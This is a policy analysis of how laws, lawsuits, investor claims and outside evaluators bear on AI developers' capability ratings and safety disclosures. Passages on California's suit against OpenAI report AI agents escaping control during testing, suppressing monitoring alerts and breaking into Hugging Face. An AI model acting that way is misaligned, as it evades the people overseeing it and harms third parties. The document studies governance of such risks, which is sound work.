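New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will let the state's attorney general sue large developers for making false statements or failing to file required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators originally passed a bill with maximums of $10 million and $30 million, so New York cut its penalties as sharply as California did. Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

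The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imaginary developer, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The Commission gained this power only in August 2026, so the Act has little enforcement history.

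The Act has no general ban on misleading statements in a system card, but the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. If the imaginary developer answered such a request with only the first run, its reply would be incomplete, and the Commission would not need to prove dishonesty. Even the database fault might lead to a fine if the developer had been careless.

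Developers can also sign a voluntary code of practice under the Act. Signatories agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable and the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. The public reports that Reed and colleagues studied did not include those conditions, and the code does not require developers to publish the full report.

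### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent to mislead, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so a company can break the law with a claim it sincerely believes.

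The FTC has already applied this rule to AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado for advertising that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text.

The imaginary developer's claim is harder to challenge because the first run gave it some basis, and a customer who wants a coding assistant may not care whether the model could attack a power grid. The FTC would have an easier case if the developer had made the claim to businesses deciding whether to let the model act on their networks. Even then, a first violation usually leads to an order governing the company's future conduct, with no fine. A company that breaches such an order can owe more than $50,000 per violation.

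In September 2026, a senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over potential dangers to consumers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes this as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. Such investigations can take years, and this one has not yet produced a public finding about any developer's capability ratings.

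### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Most states have their own laws against deceptive practices, and Florida used its law to sue OpenAI in June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that four of the ten counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, another alleges fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state also sued Sam Altman personally. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least seven other states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users, including the effects of dangerous medical advice. None of these lawsuits requires a court to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

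California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026. He sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about close monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its own internal policies.

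Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and the complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. The incidents SB 53 requires developers to report mostly involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. Its bans on misleading statements don't depend on an incident, so Bonta could in principle have tried to use them.

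The older Unfair Competition Law may be easier to use than SB 53. Under it, a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. A prosecutor does not have to show a catastrophic risk, and the law has no good-faith exception like the one in SB 53. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but California courts have counted violations by the number of people or messages involved. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal the $1 million maximum under SB 53. Bonta also wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

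OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has identified. Bonta alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. The complaint describes the company's response to the subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe.

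The suit could help outsiders understand how OpenAI reached its ratings even if Bonta loses. In Myrow (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Internal messages might show what the people who rated GPT-5.6 Sol knew on 9 July. Myrow adds that this depends on the parties not settling before trial.

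### Investors and opinions

OpenAI and Anthropic were heading towards stock market listings in 2026. Securities law could expose the imaginary developer to larger claims than any of the laws above, because investors can sue for what they lost.

Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, bans false statements of important facts, and omissions that make a statement misleading, in connection with the sale of shares. It covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce it, and so can investors who relied on the statement and lost money. Both must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. For wilful violations, prosecutors can seek fines of up to $25 million for a company and up to 20 years in prison for an individual.

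A company that lists its shares must also publish a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue the company if that statement is false or misleading, without proving that the company knew or was careless. This stricter rule would apply if the imaginary developer's registration statement repeated its conclusion that its model is incapable of serious harm.

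In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement under Section 11 merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it does not hold the opinion, if its statement of the opinion includes a false fact, or if it leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion that would make a reasonable investor see it differently. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The Court added that a company need not disclose all contrary evidence, because investors do not expect every fact to support an opinion.

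Omitting the run looks serious by that standard. Investors would probably assume that a published conclusion accounted for the company's strongest test, and the omitted result was well above the company's own warning score. The developer's best defence would be an analysis, written before the release, of why the better tools gave the model unrealistic help.

Suppose the company is worth $500 billion and its shares fall by 4%, or $20 billion, when the run becomes public. If investors who bought after the card came out hold 5% of the shares, they have lost about $1 billion, a thousand times the SB 53 maximum. They would still have to prove that the hidden result caused the fall. The shares might have dropped because the developer now faces a delay or a lawsuit, and lawyers could argue for years about how much of that loss counts.

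So far, securities regulators have mostly punished companies for overstating what their AI products could do. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. A developer that wrongly concludes its model is incapable of serious harm understates what the model can do. That can matter just as much to an investor, because acknowledging that a model has crossed a capability threshold can delay the product and add to its costs.

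The table compares the four versions of the imaginary card, assuming that the statement was important enough for each law to apply.

| What happened | SB 53 | FTC and state deception law | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Liable unless the statement was honest and reasonable | Liable, whatever the intent | Liable if the developer knew or was reckless |
| Opinion not honestly held | Liable | Liable | Liable |
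| Honest opinion, contrary test omitted | Depends on whether the omission was reasonable | Depends on the impression left with customers | Depends on how misleading the omission was, and on knowledge or recklessness |
| Honest error | Not liable if reasonable | Possibly liable if the claim lacked a reasonable basis | Not liable |

A developer that keeps an inability conclusion through motivated reasoning will usually fall in the third row, where the law is least certain.

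### Why vague thresholds weaken liability

Someone who accuses a developer of making a false statement has to show what would have made it true. This is easy if the developer wrote that the model completed fewer than five of ten attacks. It is much harder if the developer wrote that the model had not reached the Critical threshold, because that depends on whether a target was "hardened", and experts can disagree about that.

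The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first public attempt to use SB 53 in this way. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February 2026 that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By mid-November the office had announced no action on the complaint, though an unannounced investigation could still be under way. It said in October that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

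If the complaint reached a court, the good-faith exception would protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance if they were reasonable, but it would not excuse a breach of the framework. The court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. They also hesitate to penalise a company under a rule that did not give it fair notice, but OpenAI wrote this rule itself, so its claim to have lacked notice is fairly weak.

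A developer can also change its rules. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with a justification. This makes the change visible, but the developer doesn't have to show that the new rule is as safe as the old one. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan he thought the law required little of a company beyond adopting a plan of its choice, communicating honestly about it and changing it as needed.

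These rules give a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague thresholds, since a developer can hardly break a promise to make a "holistic" assessment. If it commits to a number instead, anyone can check whether it kept its promise. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but they can do that without naming a score.

### What liability does to disclosure and testing

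The imaginary developer can remove most of its legal risk just by reporting the seven successes and explaining why it still thinks the model is below the threshold. Readers could then judge the explanation for themselves, as they could when Anthropic published the awkward first answers to its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. Laws against misleading statements are therefore better at exposing doubts about a conclusion than at making a developer withdraw it.

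Legal penalties can still affect the decision to concede. In the decision model's first example, conceding cost the developer $200 million, its share of the harm was $1 billion, and it conceded once it thought there was a 20% chance that the model was over the threshold. Suppose the developer also has an even chance of having to pay a legal penalty if the model is over the threshold. A $1 million penalty barely changes the 20%, but a $600 million fine lowers it to about 15%, and a $1 billion payment to investors lowers it to about 13%. The current maximum penalties under state AI laws therefore have almost no financial effect, though a public finding of dishonesty would hurt a company in other ways.

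Liability can also lead developers to publish less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk. Securities law has a similar effect. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 over pure silence, only over statements that an omission makes misleading. A developer that publishes a conclusion with selected scores thus takes a bigger legal risk than one that publishes neither. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring a minimum report, and its good-faith exception makes it safer to add more. Without that exception, the law might punish false reassurance more often, but cautious lawyers would probably cut the reports to the minimum.

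California's lawsuit shows another way candour can hurt a developer. Bonta argues that the break-in was foreseeable partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew its models were dangerous. He also cites the company's own reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that had insisted its models were harmless would have given him fewer statements to cite. But it would also have been more exposed to a claim of deception, and a court might well judge a company more harshly for ignoring its own warning than for giving none.

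I would worry more about the effect on testing if developers were free to choose whether to test, but SB 53 still leaves them a good deal of choice.

 

If a company is liable only for statements it knew were misleading, it has a reason to avoid tests that might contradict them. If the imaginary developer had never run the better-equipped test, it would have had no contrary result to hide, and its conclusion would have looked more sincere. Suppose its staff expected a 30% chance of an unwelcome score. Running the test would then mean a 30% chance of having to choose between an embarrassing disclosure and a legal risk, and the developer could avoid that choice by skipping the test.

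Legal duties to test limit how far developers can avoid testing their models. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it skips a test that its own framework requires, but it also decides which tests the framework includes. The EU's AI Act requires evaluation whatever the developer has promised. The FTC requires a reasonable basis for claims, so publishing a confident claim after very little testing is risky. California is considering going further. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

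## Proposals to counter the incentive

In the decision model, a developer concedes a threshold when p × H is larger than C. Legal penalties raise H. Other proposals change who has to prove what, who estimates p, or how large C is. Anthropic took a different approach in February 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause if it could not implement the safeguards that a threshold required. People who worry about the incentive disagree about whether this helped.

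### Acting before there is proof

One proposal is to reverse the burden of proof, so that a developer installs stronger safeguards unless it can show that its model is well below the threshold. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI did it for ChatGPT agent and Astra, and NTI recommends it to other developers. A rule requiring these safeguards only after a model was proven to have crossed the threshold would not have required either company to install them at that point.

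How strict the rule is depends on what counts as ruling a capability out. Suppose a developer has to get p below 1%. If it starts at 20% and the model fails the tests, those tests must miss no more than about 4% of capable models:

0.2 × 0.04 / (0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 1%.

If it starts at 50%, the tests must miss no more than about 1%. Nobody knows the true miss rate of today's tests, so a developer that took the rule literally would concede nearly every close case, some of them unnecessarily.

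Another drawback of precaution is that it can work well as a rule for one company's safeguards and still do little to persuade its rivals to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments. When it announced its new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that this had mostly failed, because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous makes a weak case to others. Better evidence came too slowly to help, since more powerful models were available by the time a laboratory study of biological risk was finished.

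The pressure can also shift to the developer's claim that it has ruled out the capability. Anthropic made that claim for Opus 4.6 based mainly on a staff survey. A numerical margin leaves less room for that pressure. If a score of 60% would be dangerous and better elicitation could plausibly double a score, the safeguards should start at 30%. Google's alert thresholds work this way. But a margin is much harder to check if the developer doesn't publish the number, and Google didn't publish its number for AI research.

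### Fixing the standard before the results

Before testing, a developer can also publish which results would change its conclusion. It would name the tests, the number of attempts, the tools and the score that counts as a warning. The STREAM reporting standard covers part of this, and Anthropic did some of it for its staff survey on Opus 4.5. Developers' policies commonly include an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Publishing specific commitments, such as making ten attempts, would let outsiders check whether the developer kept them, which they cannot do with an intention.

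The best evidence that committing to a measure in advance works comes from medicine, where researchers now register a trial's main measure beforehand. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, around when registration became standard, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with two of 25 published later. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But the drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously been choosing their measures after seeing the data.

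Some people at Anthropic think the company's experience counts against fixed standards. Drake Thomas, an employee quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that sensible, precise thresholds were extremely hard to specify years in advance, and that trying to do so distorted incentives and judgement. He is probably right about setting thresholds years ahead, but a developer about to test a model already has its predecessor's scores and knows which tests are close to saturation. It could write the standard a few weeks before testing and include a rule for saturated tests, such as treating the threshold as crossed unless the model fails a second test named in the standard.

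Few developers are likely to do this voluntarily, because a precise promise is easier to break and easier to sue over.

### Giving the judgement to outsiders

Outside testing lets someone other than the company that benefits judge whether a model is dangerous. For years, outside testers mostly got a short time with a finished model, on the developer's terms. METR had more access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For a pilot review in October 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. But reviewers in this position see only what the company sends and what they think to ask for. If another team at the company had run a better test and got an alarming score, the reviewers might never hear of it.

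In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI promised to do something similar.

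Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving outside evaluators access to the evidence behind its safety decisions so that they could publish their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explained that it could not publish all of this evidence itself because some of it would help attackers or competitors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees got company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

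The most important change is that Anthropic has no veto over the embedded team's findings. When METR reviewed the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Now it can only remove material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and legal advice. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR may say publicly that a cut was excessive, as long as it does not reveal what was cut. The team normally doesn't see model architecture, because its members might also work for other companies. It also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

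These terms do not cover all three levels of Anthropic's evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish. A developer could therefore let an embedded team criticise it freely while stopping a specialist in biological weapons from publishing an unwelcome result. The embedded team could still learn of that result if its access is as broad as Anthropic describes.

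### Whether embedded evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses money from developers but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of its funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes, a power that banks do not have over their supervisors.

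Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, which address the worry about publication but not those about ties and revocable access. METR's record partly answers Gyges, since it published its criticism of the report on Opus 4.6 even though Anthropic could have blocked it. However, METR also agreed that the risk was very low, so its review embarrassed the company but didn't threaten a release. Nobody yet knows how either side would behave if METR found that a model about to go on sale exceeded a threshold.

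Six people are also very few for a company with thousands of employees. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, though he still preferred the arrangement to none. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can hire more staff, but a conflict of interest is harder to resolve with money.

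A small team can still deter misconduct if it chooses for itself what to examine. If it looked closely at one rating decision in five, picked at random, it would miss any particular bad decision 80% of the time, but a developer that made five would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one examined. The deterrent doesn't work if the company steers the team towards its best work.

Outside access also creates a security risk for the developer. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one involving a stolen key to publicly available models, though it believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information. A developer honestly worried about theft would ask for many of the same restrictions as one with something to hide.

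*Audit cards* would help readers judge these arrangements. Researchers proposed them in 2025 as a standard summary to accompany evaluations, covering who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access they had, what protected the integrity of their work, and who reviewed it. For METR, a card would list its social ties, its free use of models and the redaction rules alongside its verdict. This would not make METR more independent, but it would help readers decide how much to discount the verdict.

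Even a fully independent evaluator at Anthropic can only publish its findings. Publication makes a doubtful conclusion harder for the company to keep, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

### Protecting people who disagree

Employees know more than outsiders, and several measures are meant to make it safer for them to speak up. California law protects some whistleblowers. Under Anthropic's new policy, staff can report possible violations anonymously, and employees with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted risk reports, as Williams and Freund describe. Wide internal access may be the most useful of these measures, because every reader who knows that a test result is missing could object.

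Evidence that such channels change ratings is hard to find, partly because the channels are confidential. They also fit this problem imperfectly. An evaluator who thinks colleagues judged an ambiguous result too leniently has a disagreement to report, which is usually not a violation, especially when the policy relies heavily on judgement.

Publishing evaluators' disagreement would address this more directly. Suppose ten evaluators separately estimate the chance that a model is over the threshold, and eight say 2% while two say 40%. The median is 2%, which sounds reassuring, but the average is 9.6%, and readers would want to know what the two who said 40% had seen. Anthropic did something close to this when it reported the first answers to its survey on Opus 4.6.

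Staff may give safer answers if they expect to see them in print or in court. A developer can reduce this effect by collecting the estimates anonymously before any discussion and letting an outsider hold the originals. It can do less about the financial interest of employees who own shares.

### Making the cost equal for everyone

In the earlier example, a rival's imminent release doubled what the developer would lose by conceding. If the rival had to meet the same requirements, most of that extra loss would disappear.

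Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for laws of this kind on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

- Developers would have to assess risks before they release a frontier model, and also when they start training one or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test and audit the models, and the authorities could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk.
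- Independent evaluators would get access close to an employee's.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the authorities could extend the wait.
- The authorities could also stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities.

Amodei welcomed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 but argued that a single company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggested tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how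 well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score. A threshold based on perplexity would be harder to dispute than one that depends on whether a target was "hardened". But a model's perplexity would be weak evidence of whether it could help with a weapon, and no evidence of whether people could control it.

Developers have evened out the burden of safety practices to some extent by voluntarily copying one another. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and in September 2026 OpenAI promised to match the commitment on embedded evaluators. Amodei credits competition for staff with much of this. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, approves of this tactic but objects that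 Anthropic's strategy also draws its rivals into racing on capability, and that even Anthropic's best practices remain inadequate.

Critics can accuse large companies of writing common rules to suit themselves. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from a conservative site, claims that the outside auditors would all be allies of Anthropic. That claim is much too sweeping, because Amodei's plan lets government agencies do the testing and would require third parties to get a licence. But a government could issue licences without strict rules on conflicts of interest, and Gyges' evidence about METR suggests that strict rules would exclude some of the most experienced evaluators.

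President Trump objects that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei would respond by tightening export controls, which he thinks would give American companies time to be careful. That makes a safety law depend on a separate, disputed policy. Companies also can't easily avoid the problem by agreeing among themselves. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

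Equal costs would also leave part of the incentive in place, because the developer would still bear only a fraction of the harm. Only holding developers liable or having someone else make the decision would address this, and Amodei's proposal includes both. Developers would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules.

### Removing the automatic consequence

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would stop developing and deploying a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, no longer does. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as protecting model weights from hostile states. Two new documents partly replace the pause. One is a public list of safety goals, which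 Anthropic says it will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. The other is a *risk report* every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company is going ahead.

| | Anthropic before February 2026 | Anthropic's version 3 | OpenAI's framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model crosses a threshold | Must have the matching safeguards | Fixed minimum safeguards for some risks; goals and a published assessment for others | Must have safeguards for High or Critical |
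| Safeguards are not ready | Pause implied | No pause implied | No release at High; development halts at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| A rival is less careful | May lower its safeguards | Need not adopt the stronger industry-wide measures | May adjust its requirements, under conditions |

Anthropic mainly argues that it could not have met the old requirements alone. It cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. A company has a very strong reason not to give a rating that would force it to do the impossible or shut down, as Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has said. Once the rating no longer triggers a pause, staff can say what they believe. Williams and Freund point out that under the new policy Anthropic could report that the risk from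 the industry is unacceptably high and still proceed.

They also thought that if Anthropic had kept the pause and relied on its exception for less careful rivals, the company would have had a reason to argue that its own model added little risk, even if it added a lot. They began with a rather negative view of version 3 and ended up preferring it, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company won't keep.

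Critics reply that the old policy worked because of the discomfort. The blogger thezvi argues that a company keeps a commitment because breaking it makes people angry, and that published aspirations create much less pressure. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build the ASL-3 safeguards. Williams and Freund partly agree with the critics. They expect that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would get far less attention than a pause, and that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. Chris Painter of METR, whom thezvi quotes, worried that danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

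Both sides could be right about the effects they describe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under the old policy a developer would have admitted that 30% of its dangerous models were dangerous, and protected all of those. Under the new policy it admits 90%. The new policy then protects more models only if the developer protects more than a third of those it admits are dangerous. Admissions also have some value even without protection, since governments and rivals can act on them.

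The early evidence on follow-through is mildly encouraging. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and plans to move more than 100 others. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, though that is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. No capability threshold required these steps. In April, thezvi promised to publicly admit being wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended and costly period. A six-week delay, with smaller research projects continuing, probably falls short of that. Anthropic also chose the delay while the whole industry was under scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in.

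Candour may also be harder than the new policy allows for. Hot Air reports that Anthropic has sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A report of unacceptable risk could lower the share price and draw regulators' attention, even if it didn't halt any work. Anthropic writes the reports, decides what to redact and judges its own progress. The policy requires an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the report is significantly redacted. The embedded evaluators go well beyond that requirement, but Anthropic added them voluntarily and could remove them.

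Removing the automatic consequence makes much more sense for requirements that a company cannot meet than for those that are merely expensive. Anthropic wrote that it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, which suggests that a binding threshold can work if someone first checks that the safeguards are achievable.

### OpenAI's unpublished rewrite

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, and outside organisations were to take part, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published the new version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union and names the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

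Meanwhile, the old thresholds still apply. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two months earlier, Astra's rating had come with a pause and a delay, but OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Cyber as a specialist product. OpenAI therefore seems to have had less to lose by conceding that a model could do serious harm than it did the first time, as the decision model predicts. The rating may even make the model more attractive to security professionals.

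OpenAI has also added requirements outside the framework. In November it described safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI says its safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour slow down releases. It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. These requirements depend less on showing that a model is incapable of serious harm, because even a very capable model has to meet them. But OpenAI wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

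In its rewrite, OpenAI could keep its thresholds and make the wording precise, which would deal with the disputes over "hardened" targets and long-range autonomy, or it could follow Anthropic and replace automatic requirements with an overall judgement. Its call for shared thresholds suggests that it still likes the idea of fixed thresholds, at least if its competitors also have to respect them.

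### Whether writing a safety case biases the writer

Risk reports and safety cases both require a developer to write out an argument, and some safety engineers think this is a source of bias. Nancy Leveson, an accident researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could be dangerous.

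The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. In an independent review published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. A team that has cleared many AI models in a row could easily make the same assumption about the next one.

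Defenders of safety cases can answer that a developer that has decided to release a model will favour reassuring evidence whether or not it writes its argument down. A written case at least lets outsiders see which step is weak. METR could identify the faults in Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had published the reasoning. The Nimrod review recommended making safety cases shorter and more focused on real risks, rather than abandoning them.

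In the lawsuit experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, people were less biased if they read the case file before learning which side they were on. A later experiment by the same group found that asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case also reduced bias. These findings suggest that a developer could reduce bias by having its evaluators record their estimates before anyone drafts the case for release. It could then pay a separate team to write the strongest case that the model is dangerous, and give the reviewer both cases. The second team would need the same access to the model and the same computing budget as the first, or its case would be weaker for reasons unrelated to the model.
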